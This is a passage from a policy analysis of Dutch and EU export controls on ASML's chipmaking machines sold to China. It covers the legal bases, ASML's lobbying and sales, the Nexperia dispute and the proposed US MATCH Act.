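The guess was right about the vote but wrong about the article. The "article 4" that the order in the Staatscourant cites as its legal basis belongs to a Dutch decree on strategic goods, not to the EU regulation. According to the explanatory note, the decree rests on Article 9 of the EU regulation, and the order uses Article 9 to require licences for goods the EU does not list. Mayer Brown had identified the right provision in February 2023.

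Article 9 also suited the government's purpose better than Article 4. Under Article 4, officials would have had to tell ASML that particular machines might be intended for weapons, though most of its Chinese customers made ordinary commercial chips. The article's clause on military uses requires an arms embargo imposed by a formal decision, and the EU's embargo on China, which dates from a 1989 declaration by its leaders, arguably does not qualify. Article 9 let the government control a type of machine by listing it, without accusing any customer. It also let the government cite public security, a broader ground than the weapons and military uses in Article 4.

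### The Trade and Technology Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Before they asked for a Dutch list, US officials tried to work through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which was set up in 2021 with a working group on export controls. Politico attributed their failure to the EU's lack of say over its members' national security.

The EU could act on exports when its members agreed. In 2022, in close coordination with Washington, it restricted technology exports to Russia through sanctions that all 27 governments approved. Its members had no such agreement on China. In January 2023 CEPA found no European consensus on which technologies were strategic, let alone on how far to limit China's development. The Commission could discuss ASML's machines with the Americans but could not promise that Dutch officials would refuse a licence.

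The Wassenaar Arrangement looked more promising, since the EU updates its common list to match whatever the group adopts. A single decision there would have committed Japan, the United States and every EU country to control immersion machines. But any member could block it, and Russia had made clear that it would veto any changes, according to CSIS.

The Wassenaar list already covered EUV machines, and the group's founding documents let each country decide whether to approve or refuse its own sales. The Dutch could therefore let ASML's EUV licence lapse in 2019 without consulting anyone in Brussels. They needed new rules for immersion machines because the list's formula for feature size left them out.

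### How the EU adopted part of the Dutch list

The Commission eventually expanded the common list. On 8 September 2025 it adopted an update that included goods EU governments supported controlling, even though the international groups had not reached unanimity on them, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had two months to object. Neither blocked the update, and it took effect on 15 November. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

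Before the EU updated its common control list, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden had also adopted national controls on new technologies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* points out that these controls differed in wording and coverage. The common list spared companies those differences and changed little for the Dutch, who already controlled most of the added goods. The Dutch note in the Staatscourant mentions only two products that were new to them, and the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either.

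CSIS had written in 2023 that EU-wide controls required unanimous consent. That is true of sanctions, but the common list works differently:

| Way to control immersion machines | Who must agree | Outcome for the NXT:2000i and later models |
|---|---|---|
| National list under Article 9 | The Dutch trade minister | Licences required from 1 September 2023 |
| EU common list | The Commission, unless Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects | Licences required from 15 November 2025 |
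| Wassenaar list | All 42 members, including Russia | No consensus |
| EU sanctions | All 27 EU governments | Not used |

The obstacle to updating the EU's common list in 2023 was that the regulation ties changes to commitments that governments have made in the international export control groups. Russia was blocking the addition of some goods there, and the Commission had not yet tried to add such goods to the EU list. A single reluctant government could not have vetoed an update.

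Dutch officials still decide ASML's export licence applications for the newer immersion machines, but the Netherlands can no longer abolish the licence requirement by itself, as it could when the machines were only on its national control list. This makes part of the Dutch commitment more durable for Washington, although a later Dutch government could still approve more sales.

### Was it wise to act alone?

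The best argument for a national list was speed. The Dutch order took effect less than six months after Schreinemacher announced it, and more than two years before the EU list covered any immersion machines. Waiting for Brussels would have given Chinese chipmakers that much longer to buy the machines.

It is also doubtful that other European governments wanted the decision. CEPA reported that Rutte had opened talks with Germany and France as a first step towards a continental approach, partly because a Dutch restriction would also affect ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. But in IO+'s late 2023 article *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations said other members were reluctant to have the debate, and that France insisted exports must remain a national matter.

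The drawback was that a country of 18 million people faced both Washington and Beijing largely by itself. Although China could hurt ASML, the United States could hurt many more Dutch exporters. Veselinovič and de Graaff (2026) report in *Geoeconomic Exposure and EU Industrial Policy* that ASML earned 36% of its sales in China in 2024 and only 16% in the United States. But for the Dutch economy as a whole, the United States was the larger market, buying 16.5% of the goods that the Netherlands exported outside the EU, compared with 9% for China.

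A joint European decision might have reduced the risk of Chinese retaliation, because Beijing would have had to punish 27 countries or explain why it was singling out one. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, made this argument in early 2023, and CSIS found it persuasive. Schreinemacher seems to have at least partly agreed. She told parliament that the government had been in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states to win support, and wanted to embed the national list in Europe as far as possible.

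But European backing could also have made a Dutch refusal more likely. In the earlier model of the Dutch choice, the Dutch did better by consenting to a modest demand if the chance of US action was above 60%. Suppose European support halves the other losses from consenting, such as those from Chinese retaliation, from 12 to 6. The threshold then falls to 55%. If the prospect of a dispute with the whole EU also cuts the chance of US action from 65% to 50%, the Dutch switch from consenting to refusing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Washington had reason to prefer talks with The Hague alone, even though a European agreement would have covered more countries.

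It is hard to know whether a larger group would have resisted more. Veselinovič and de Graaff cite Anderson and Steinberg's finding that EU countries with large exports to China and investments there were especially worried about retaliation, so US pressure tended to divide the EU. Those governments might have blocked a joint policy in 2023. By 2025 they could accept the Dutch controls with little harm to themselves, because most of the harm had already fallen on the Dutch. The 2025 update is therefore poor evidence that Brussels would have agreed two years earlier.

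### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

In late 2023 the EU gained a way to respond to economic pressure on one of its members. According to Gehrke, the idea dates from 2018, when Trump threatened sanctions on European companies trading with Iran. It became more urgent after China boycotted Lithuanian goods over Lithuania's ties with Taiwan.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign state uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months, and a qualified majority of member governments then decides whether the case amounts to coercion. The Commission tries to resolve the dispute through talks and can respond with tariffs or other restrictions if they fail.

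In late October 2023, after the US government had restricted ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines, Volt's leader, Laurens Dassen, proposed a motion calling for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument against the US measures. Parliament rejected it. The instrument was not yet in force, so the motion could at most have committed the government to raise the case in Brussels.

Schreinemacher gave two reasons against using it, according to IO+. She did not think the US rule was economic coercion of an EU member state, and she said the restrictions were not directed at the Netherlands.

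Frans-Paul van der Putten, the China analyst who had warned a year earlier that US rules threatened European autonomy, disagreed. He argued that Washington was infringing Dutch sovereignty by deciding which machines could leave the country, a decision that belonged to the Dutch government. If the instrument did not cover such a case, he said, the EU should change it. His co-author Sanne van der Lugt, who had worked for Volt until that August, thought that tolerating the rule would make the Netherlands look like an unreliable trading partner. She also said that the earlier agreement on EUV had included an understanding that sales of older DUV machines could continue. If so, Washington had gone back on its word, but no public document confirms that understanding.

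The minister's case was weaker than it sounded. The US rule exempted machines from any country that put them on its own export control list. Japan had already done so, which left the Netherlands as the country with a reason to change its policy. That comes close to the instrument's definition. The US government could reply that it was only avoiding duplicate controls and acting on a genuine security concern, which EU officials also have to consider. An earlier private threat to restrict ASML's machines unless the Dutch did so would fit the definition better, but the Dutch government could hardly complain of such a threat after presenting the controls as its own decision.

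Politics probably mattered more than the definition. Gehrke did not expect the EU to use the instrument in this case, because the restrictions were a major story only in the Netherlands and the United States was too important an ally. When the Dutch themselves listed the two models in September 2024, they also removed the measure that Dassen had wanted the EU to challenge.

### The Blocking Statute

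The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 is a law against foreign rules that reach into Europe. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, prevents European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for losses caused by those laws. In 2023 the annex listed only US sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran, not the Export Administration Regulations, under which Washington restricted ASML's machines. The statute therefore left ASML free to comply with US export controls.

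The Commission can add laws to the annex, but doing so might have hurt ASML more than it helped. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, but many large European companies still left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. ASML would have faced a similar choice between breaking EU law and risking its supply of American lasers.

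## What did ASML's lobbying achieve?

ASML opposed most of the restrictions on its sales to China. It could argue with the Dutch and US governments but not defy them, because it needed export licences from The Hague and parts from the United States. It was also new to this kind of politics. Veselinovič and de Graaff write in a case study in *Politics and Governance* that ASML set up its first government affairs team in response to the US campaign. It then stepped up its lobbying in The Hague, Brussels and Washington, with help from industry associations, experts and members of the Dutch parliament.

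### Registers, spending and books

ASML appears in the lobbying registers of the EU, Germany and the United States, but these are of limited use for working out what it asked for. ProPublica's *Lobbying by ASML Netherlands B.V*, a page based on US filings, names two lobbyists but gives no sums. In its advocacy report for 2025, ASML (2026) lists better access to world markets among its objectives but does not mention any particular export rule.

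The company also reports spending €1.04 million on memberships and outside advice in 2023, €1.2 million in 2024 and €1.77 million in 2025. The whole increase went to VNO-NCW, the Dutch employers' federation, which received €250,000 in 2023 and €1.07 million in 2025. Payments to the US Semiconductor Industry Association fell from €86,000 to €60,000 over the same period. ASML may have been concentrating on The Hague, or its VNO-NCW membership fee may only have grown with the company. The sums don't include the salaries of ASML's own lobbyists, and they are tiny beside its sales of €32.7 billion. As the country's most valuable company, ASML could probably get a meeting with a minister without this spending.

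Journalists' books reveal more. Marc Hijink, a reporter for the newspaper NRC, followed ASML from the inside for over three years to write *Focus*. He drew on about 300 conversations, according to Computable, and interviewed ASML's managers and politicians in Brussels, Washington and The Hague. According to the "about Marc Hijink" page on the book's website, *Focus – the ASML Way*, ASML neither paid for the book nor interfered with its content.

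ASML disputes a second Dutch book, published by Bloomberg journalists in November 2025, that describes a broken gentlemen's agreement. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies that the company offered to act on behalf of any government or knowingly broke an agreement with the Dutch, the Americans or anyone else. A writer at the trade publication Bits&Chips called the story of the agreement thinly sourced. He added that a Bloomberg reporter had once told him privately that the US government deliberately leaked the information behind some ASML stories. This is one man's account of a private conversation, but it is a reason for caution because so much of what the public knows about the talks comes from Bloomberg.

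### What ASML argued

ASML's oldest argument is that export controls make China develop substitutes faster. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would have this effect. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reports that he also expected illegal copying of Western technology to speed up.

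Export bans could plausibly speed up China's development of its own lithography machines. A new lithography company needs customers who will put up with its poor early machines, and Chinese factories have little reason to do so unless they are barred from buying ASML's. But the Chinese government wanted China to make its own machines before the controls began, so some of the progress would have come anyway. The controls also limit what Chinese factories can make while China develops substitutes. The argument that bans speed up Chinese development is strongest for older machines, which Chinese companies could copy soonest, and weakest for EUV.

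When ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, called DUV technology mature in 2022, he relied on a related argument, that older machines serve ordinary chips. Most of the chips that Chinese factories make with these machines are ordinary. But an NXT:1980i, one of the older immersion models, can print ordinary chips one month and contribute to 7 nm chips the next, so a machine's age doesn't show which chips it will be used to make.

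Wennink also complained that the burden was unfair. Under the controls at the time, American companies could sell Chinese customers chips made on EUV machines, but ASML could not sell them the machines. "ASML has already sacrificed," he told NRC, as van Gerven reports in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*. He said American toolmakers had even profited from the EUV ban, because Chinese factories had to print layers in several exposures and so needed more American equipment.

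Dassen used a newer version of this argument in October 2026. He said China was still importing considerable quantities of 3 nm and 4 nm chips, while Congress wanted to block eleven-year-old machine technology. However, a government can stop chip sales later, whereas a lithography machine that has already been sold can keep printing chips for decades. Allowing chip sales while blocking machine sales can therefore be consistent, although it also suits American chip companies.

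Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, questioned Washington's motives more openly. In September 2024 he called the US restrictions increasingly "economically motivated" and said the national security case was getting harder to make (van Gerven (2024), *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). The next month he said he hoped the Dutch government and the EU would push back. By March 2025 he was warning that Europe's leading companies might leave if they did not get enough support (van Gerven (2025), *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*).

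ASML sounded much calmer when it spoke to investors. After the US rules of December 2024, ASML (2024) said it did not expect them to change its long-term scenarios, because these depend on world demand for wafers, wherever the factories are. If a chip is not made in China, someone will make it elsewhere, probably on an ASML machine. In January 2023, a Citi analyst had told Fortune (2023) that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not meaningfully alter the company's long-term growth. These statements, which ministers could also read, made it harder for ASML to argue that it could not afford the controls. The MATCH Act would cost ASML more, about 10% of revenue by JPMorgan's estimate (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

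### Record sales to China

While ASML was arguing against the controls, its sales to China more than tripled. ASML reports China's share of system sales, which are sales of machines, and its share of total net sales, which also include service and upgrades. China's share of total sales has therefore been lower than its share of system sales since 2023. Journalists often confuse the two. Caixin Global (2026), for example, reports China's 33% share of system sales in 2025 as a share of total sales.

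| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total net sales | Total sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% | about €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | no forecast | about 20% | about €8.6–9.0 billion |

The amount for 2026 is 20% of the €43–45 billion in total sales that ASML (2026) forecast in July. On that forecast, sales to China would fall by less than a tenth, and most of the fall in China's share would come from growth elsewhere. In January, ASML expected total sales of €34–39 billion, of which the same 20% would have been €6.8–7.8 billion.

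Part of the surge came from customers buying ahead of the rules. A Chinese chipmaker that bought a machine too early would lose some interest on its money, but one that waited too long might never get the machine. After the Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023, customers had until the end of that year to take delivery of ASML's newer immersion models. Machines outside the rules also became attractive because customers could guess that the controls would be extended to them, as later happened with the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

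The timing shows that older machines mattered a great deal. In the first half of 2024, after ASML had stopped delivering the newer models, China's share of system sales reached 49%. In August, Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers were mostly buying older, unrestricted equipment for ordinary chips (van den Berg and De Clercq).

ASML gives a different explanation. It says it "underserved" China before 2022 and then worked through a backlog of orders, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. This is probably also true. ASML had a waiting list of about two years in January 2023, so Chinese companies must have ordered many of that year's deliveries before the Dutch announced anything. But they may have placed some of those orders as a precaution, since the EUV campaign and the measures against Huawei had already shown what Washington might do.

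Stockpiling and a backlog can't keep sales high forever, and ASML has repeatedly expected a fall. It forecast a Chinese share of around 25% for 2025, but the actual share was higher. In October 2025, ASML (2025) predicted a significant decline for 2026, but the decline now looks small. Zhang reports Fouquet saying in October 2026 that new factories in China should support demand in 2027 and beyond. So a good part of the demand seems to come from the ordinary expansion of Chinese chipmaking, which the Dutch rules mostly don't restrict.

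Record sales gave ASML a reason to lobby, because any delay or exemption was worth a lot of money to the company. But they also made its case harder to argue, because Dutch ministers could see from its results that the controls had not hurt it yet, and US officials could see that China was still buying.

### Project Beethoven

On 28 March 2024 the Dutch government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion package to strengthen the chip industry around Eindhoven. ASML had alarmed the cabinet by saying it was considering expanding outside the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) said it expected ASML to keep investing in the country and to stay based there, including for tax purposes.

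The money covers the period to 2030. About €1.06 billion goes to transport, €450 million to education and €425 million to housing. The central government pays €1.73 billion of the total, and the region and businesses pay the rest. Local politicians had wanted more, and Eindhoven's mayor, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, had asked for €5–8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch government secures 2.5 billion euros for the Eindhoven microchip sector*.

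Veselinovič and de Graaff suggest that ASML's fight against the controls "arguably" prepared the ground for this package, which they describe as compensation. The evidence for this is weak. ASML had complained about a shortage of skilled workers, housing, transport and electricity, and the package deals with most of these. An AFP report, Briefly's *'Operation Beethoven'*, links the package to fears that limits on immigration would drive the company away. ASML was also heading for its best year ever in China, so it had few lost sales to compensate for. It would probably have received much of the money even if the United States had never asked for export controls.

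One part of the package did concern export controls, and it cost almost nothing. In a letter to ASML, published as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), two ministers and a state secretary promised to do their utmost for a level playing field when they designed such measures. They also promised ASML a permanent place in the discussion:

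- officials would meet the company every two weeks;
- senior officials would meet it every month to prepare strategy;
- politicians would meet it every three months to set strategy and review progress;
- senior officials or politicians would hold extra meetings in urgent cases.

The ministries taking part included General Affairs, the prime minister's ministry, and Geoffrey van Leeuwen, the minister responsible for export licences, was among those who signed the letter. A day earlier, the US government had said publicly that it wanted allies to stop servicing advanced machines in China. The letter is the clearest evidence of what ASML's lobbying achieved, but it documents only the company's access to government and doesn't show whether that access changed any decision.

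### Which outcomes can lobbying explain?

Veselinovič and de Graaff conclude that ASML failed to prevent the controls but influenced the politics around them. In their account, the company delayed the process, sought to narrow the controls, and made them a public issue in parliament and the media. They think the government gave more weight to its dependence on American protection than to ASML's interests in China. Their study is a short illustration based on secondary sources, including Hijink's book, and they do not test whether the delays had other causes. One way to test this is to compare what ASML wanted with what it got, and to check who else wanted the same thing.

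ASML wanted narrow controls, and the 2023 order was narrow. US preferences cannot explain the narrow scope. When the Dutch published the order in June, Washington wanted to go further and stop all exports to six large Chinese chip factories, including SMIC's, according to a Reuters report cited by DutchNews.nl (2023). The report also makes it less likely that US officials raised their demands only after Huawei released its new phone that August.

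The government had promised a "surgical" choice and EU law required precise reasons, which explains the narrow scope of the Dutch controls fairly well. But ASML probably influenced the details. The official threshold matched the reading of "most advanced" that ASML had given investors three months earlier, so the company either guessed well or already had a good idea of what officials were planning. The gap lasted only until November 2023, when the US rule on the two older models took effect.

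The time allowed for deliveries is harder to credit to lobbying. ASML benefited from being able to ship its newer immersion machines until the end of 2023, and Washington would have preferred an earlier stop. But the Dutch had to write a new regulation, and a government that respects contracts would have allowed some time even if ASML had not asked. When US officials pressed for some shipments to end sooner, the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence, and ASML could not prevent this even though the deadline was only weeks away.

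If ASML's lobbying had real influence, it was most likely on servicing. The United States wanted a general halt to servicing, and The Next Web (2024) reported in September that the Dutch had been resisting since April. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* adds that maintenance and repairs were the only area in which Dutch departures from US policy under Mark Rutte had made a difference to ASML. The company had a lot of money at stake, since its 2024 sales in China totaled €10.2 billion, of which about €8.9 billion came from machines and roughly €1.3 billion from service and upgrades on machines of all kinds.

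The new prime minister, Dick Schoof, came close to acknowledging ASML's influence on 30 August 2024, a day after Bloomberg reported that the government would restrict servicing. He said ASML's economic interests were "extremely important" and that the government would weigh them against other risks. He also called ASML an innovative industry that "should not suffer under any circumstances". Schoof had led the civilian intelligence service, AIVD, so he seemed unlikely to put sales first.

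A week later his government required licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. This was compatible with his promise, because US rules already restricted those sales. ASML welcomed the change, saying it would "harmonize" licensing. The government announced nothing new on servicing, where a halt would have cost ASML money.

Still, ministers had their own reasons to refuse a halt, including the legal difficulty of controlling engineers already in China and the alarm it would have caused among ASML's other customers. Lobbying probably strengthened a position the government was already inclined to take. A month after Schoof spoke, the trade minister, Reinette Klever, described the balance differently, telling two members of parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024) that security interests carried the most weight. She added that the government consulted companies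 intensively and tried to disrupt their business as little as possible.

ASML also preferred individual licensing decisions to a ban, and the government has always insisted that it bans nothing. But Dutch export control normally works this way, so the choice can be explained without lobbying. Case-by-case licensing also suited US officials, provided that the Dutch refused the applications those officials cared about. It helped ASML very little with new sales of the most advanced immersion machines, since the company expected almost no licences for China after 2023. It may have helped more with spare parts, where officials could approve one shipment and refuse the next. Members of parliament asked Klever how many licences for parts going to China were in force and how many would expire that year, but she declined to say.

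## Has Dutch consent held since 2025?

The Dutch government has not withdrawn its consent to the controls it adopted between 2019 and April 2025. But US critics now want an end to all sales of immersion machines to China and to the servicing of those already there, and the Dutch government has agreed to neither. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline for accepting both restrictions. Dutch ministers have publicly opposed the bill, after negotiating quietly over earlier controls in 2022 and 2023.

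### Which machines can China still buy?

Chinese entities bought 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS objects that governments bar only the most advanced immersion machines from all of China. Restrictions on the others apply only to particular companies, which can still use machines they bought earlier or illegally obtain more from unrestricted buyers.

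In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, estimated how much chip production those sales could support. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, so a 70% share is about 90 machines, worth $5–7 billion. Each could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion machine has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones. The institute concludes that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers.

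At 80 exposures per wafer, 90 machines could finish at most about 2.7 million wafers a year, and only if they ran nonstop and printed only 7 nm chips. Most Chinese factories use these machines for ordinary chips. Still, a small fraction of that capacity would be enough for Huawei, which aims to have 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside its AI processors) made in 2026. If each wafer yielded only 20 good dies, an invented figure, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers, or 3% of the maximum.

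The size of China's whole fleet is less certain. The institute refers to "several hundred" DUV machines in one place and several hundred immersion machines in another. The difference matters because only about a third of the DUV machines ASML shipped in 2024 used immersion.

The 2024 sales are also a poor measure of the current Dutch rules, because most of them came before the Dutch began requiring export licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i that September. The complaint is therefore largely about applications that Dutch officials approve, and outsiders cannot tell how many there are. US rules on these two models also left a gap, because they applied only to certain factories in China, and CNAS itself calls this a loophole.

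### Why servicing matters more than new sales

If the existing machines can make all the chips Huawei wants, a ban on new sales would come too late to stop it. US critics therefore focus more on servicing, which the Dutch still allowed after declining to announce a general halt in 2024.

CNAS cites a manufacturing expert who says ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, and estimates that immersion machines in China would degrade significantly within a year without that service. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the work as constant, with ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts think the machines would be unusable within a year if those staff left.

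Nobody has tested these estimates on so many machines. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers have been upgrading old ASML machines to make 7 nm chips. Engineers who can do that could probably keep some machines running, perhaps by stripping others for parts. But according to CNAS, China has few engineers with these skills, so those who repair old machines have less time to develop new ones.

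AI Policy Bulletin also appeals directly to Dutch interests. It argues that because China works with Russia on battlefield AI, Dutch machines could indirectly strengthen the country that most threatens the Netherlands. Many steps separate a lithography machine in Shanghai from a Russian weapon, but a Dutch minister has more reason to care about this argument than about America's lead in AI.

The Dutch cabinet maintains that the existing restrictions are enough and that a full ban would do more harm than good. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, partly supports this position. They write that the Netherlands and Japan have taken significant and often discreet steps to limit both sales to advanced Chinese factories and servicing there. If so, the critics overstate the gap. But a government that restricts servicing discreetly to avoid Chinese retaliation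 cannot easily prove to Congress that it has done so.

Benson and Linafelter also warn that cutting off servicing would reduce the supply of memory chips during a shortage. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 as companies built data centres for AI. The bill's sponsors want to hold back these two firms in particular, but the reduced supply would also hurt American AI companies.

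### The suspected EUV machine

In June 2026 US officials questioned even the oldest Dutch restriction, which covers EUV machines. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Unnamed officials also said they had signs of bad faith by ASML, including exports of EUV-related equipment.

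ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. It pointed out that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are few in number and need constant servicing, so nobody could move and run one without the company noticing.

US officials have published no evidence, and ASML's argument is convincing for a complete, working machine but less so for parts, which are easier to hide. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had apparently built its own EUV prototype, which CNAS does not expect to be commercially useful before 2030. The accusation may have come from mistaking signs of this prototype for signs of an ASML machine, but this is speculation.

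### Nexperia and the price of retaliation

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch learned how much harm Chinese retaliation could do. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars. Tan recounts that the US government restricted exports to Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, in December 2024. In September 2025 it extended such restrictions to any company at least half owned by a restricted one, including Nexperia.

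The Dutch government then used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The government denied acting because of US pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the US rule if it removed Zhang.

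China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70% of the company's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, and carmakers cannot quickly approve substitutes. Volvo and Volkswagen warned of factory closures within weeks, and CSIS reports that Honda had to shut plants in Mexico. The crisis eased after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, under which Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year. China let some exports resume on 1 November. By January 2026 the Dutch had reversed their decision to take control of Nexperia.

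The affair shows that China can do great damage with cheap chips, and that the United States may settle with Beijing while an ally is still dealing with the consequences. China might respond less harshly to further limits on ASML, because in this case it was retaliating for the seizure of a Chinese-owned company, a more direct provocation than refusing an export licence.

In the earlier model of the Dutch choice, fear of retaliation raises *C*, the cost of consenting apart from lost sales. If *C* rises from 16 to 40 in the first example, the chance of US action needed for consent rises from 80% to 100%. The threat of US rules would then not win consent, even if the Dutch were sure Washington would carry it out.

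### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. The bill would give US officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. They would have to include every immersion machine, however poor its overlay, and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. More generally, the bill covers equipment that China cannot yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

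It would impose two restrictions:

- Nobody could sell or service the listed equipment anywhere in China, except at existing factories that belong to foreign companies.
- Factories that make advanced chips, and any factory that certain Chinese companies have ever owned or controlled, could not receive or get servicing for any product that US rules can reach. These companies include SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and all Chinese makers of chip equipment.

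"Servicing" includes repairs, software updates, training, remote help and advice on good maintenance. This would close the gap in American and Dutch rules on work by engineers already in China.

US officials would first ask allied governments to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". After 150 days they would have to tell Congress either that all the allies had done so or which had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps. For an ally that still fell short, they would have to:

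- claim authority over the listed equipment it exports, or restrict the use of American components in that equipment;
- require US licences for servicing at the listed factories, and refuse them;
- prohibit exports from that country to those factories of anything US rules can reach.

Like the US rules of 2023 and 2024, these rules could cover machines with any controlled American content or with a chip presumed to be made with American tools. US officials could lift the rules if the ally later complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years.

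The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has a more diplomatic tone. It describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best path. Before acting against an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then considered a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

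| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Chinese firms named in the opening findings | 15 | 5 | None |
| Licences for listed equipment | Refused as a policy | Refused as a policy | Normally refused |
| Servicing of listed equipment | Refused as a policy | Refused as a policy | Licence required |

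The committee text is stricter on servicing than its licence requirement alone suggests. Under another clause, officials must certify each year that they or an ally judge servicing applications with a presumption of denial, the same standard applied to exports.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that restrictions on named companies do not work. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, says China easily gets around them with front companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that supporters also worry that Chinese chipmakers will buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones. An immersion machine works equally well in either kind of factory, and Dutch officials cannot easily check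 where it is a year after delivery. A ban covering all of China would avoid this problem.

A common deadline could also help allies that already share the concern. As CNAS (2026) points out, no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. If the Netherlands and Japan had to act by the same day, neither would need to fear losing orders to the other.

The sponsors' appeal to fairness is only partly persuasive. Ricketts says current policy puts American companies last because the US government restricts them more than allied governments restrict their rivals. The complaint is reasonable for etching and deposition equipment, where US companies compete with Tokyo Electron and others. But no American company sells machines like ASML's, so banning immersion sales would not return lost business to a US rival.

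CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute both want tighter controls but would rather get them through diplomacy. CNAS calls using the foreign direct product rule against unwilling allies "an extreme measure", but says it could strengthen the US negotiating position. The institute considers the rule a last resort and expects that using it would reduce ASML's revenue, cause deep friction with the Netherlands and probably provoke Chinese retaliation. Both think the danger from Chinese AI chips justifies accepting these consequences.

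Benson and Linafelter object that more restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools. They report that since December 2025 China has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, while Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. These facts arguably support the sponsors' case more, because China is pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not the bill passes and is still far from achieving it in lithography.

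Their practical objection is stronger, because the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls might struggle to reach detailed agreements with several allies in 150 days. It has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated the earlier deals, and has cut back contact with foreign governments. However, they go too far in writing that the Dutch cannot control equipment outside the Wassenaar list, since the Dutch did so by ministerial order in 2023.

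### From committee to the defence bill

The House committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports it. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which often carries measures that might not pass alone. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that the MATCH Act would be in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position on the act, and much of the technology industry opposed it.

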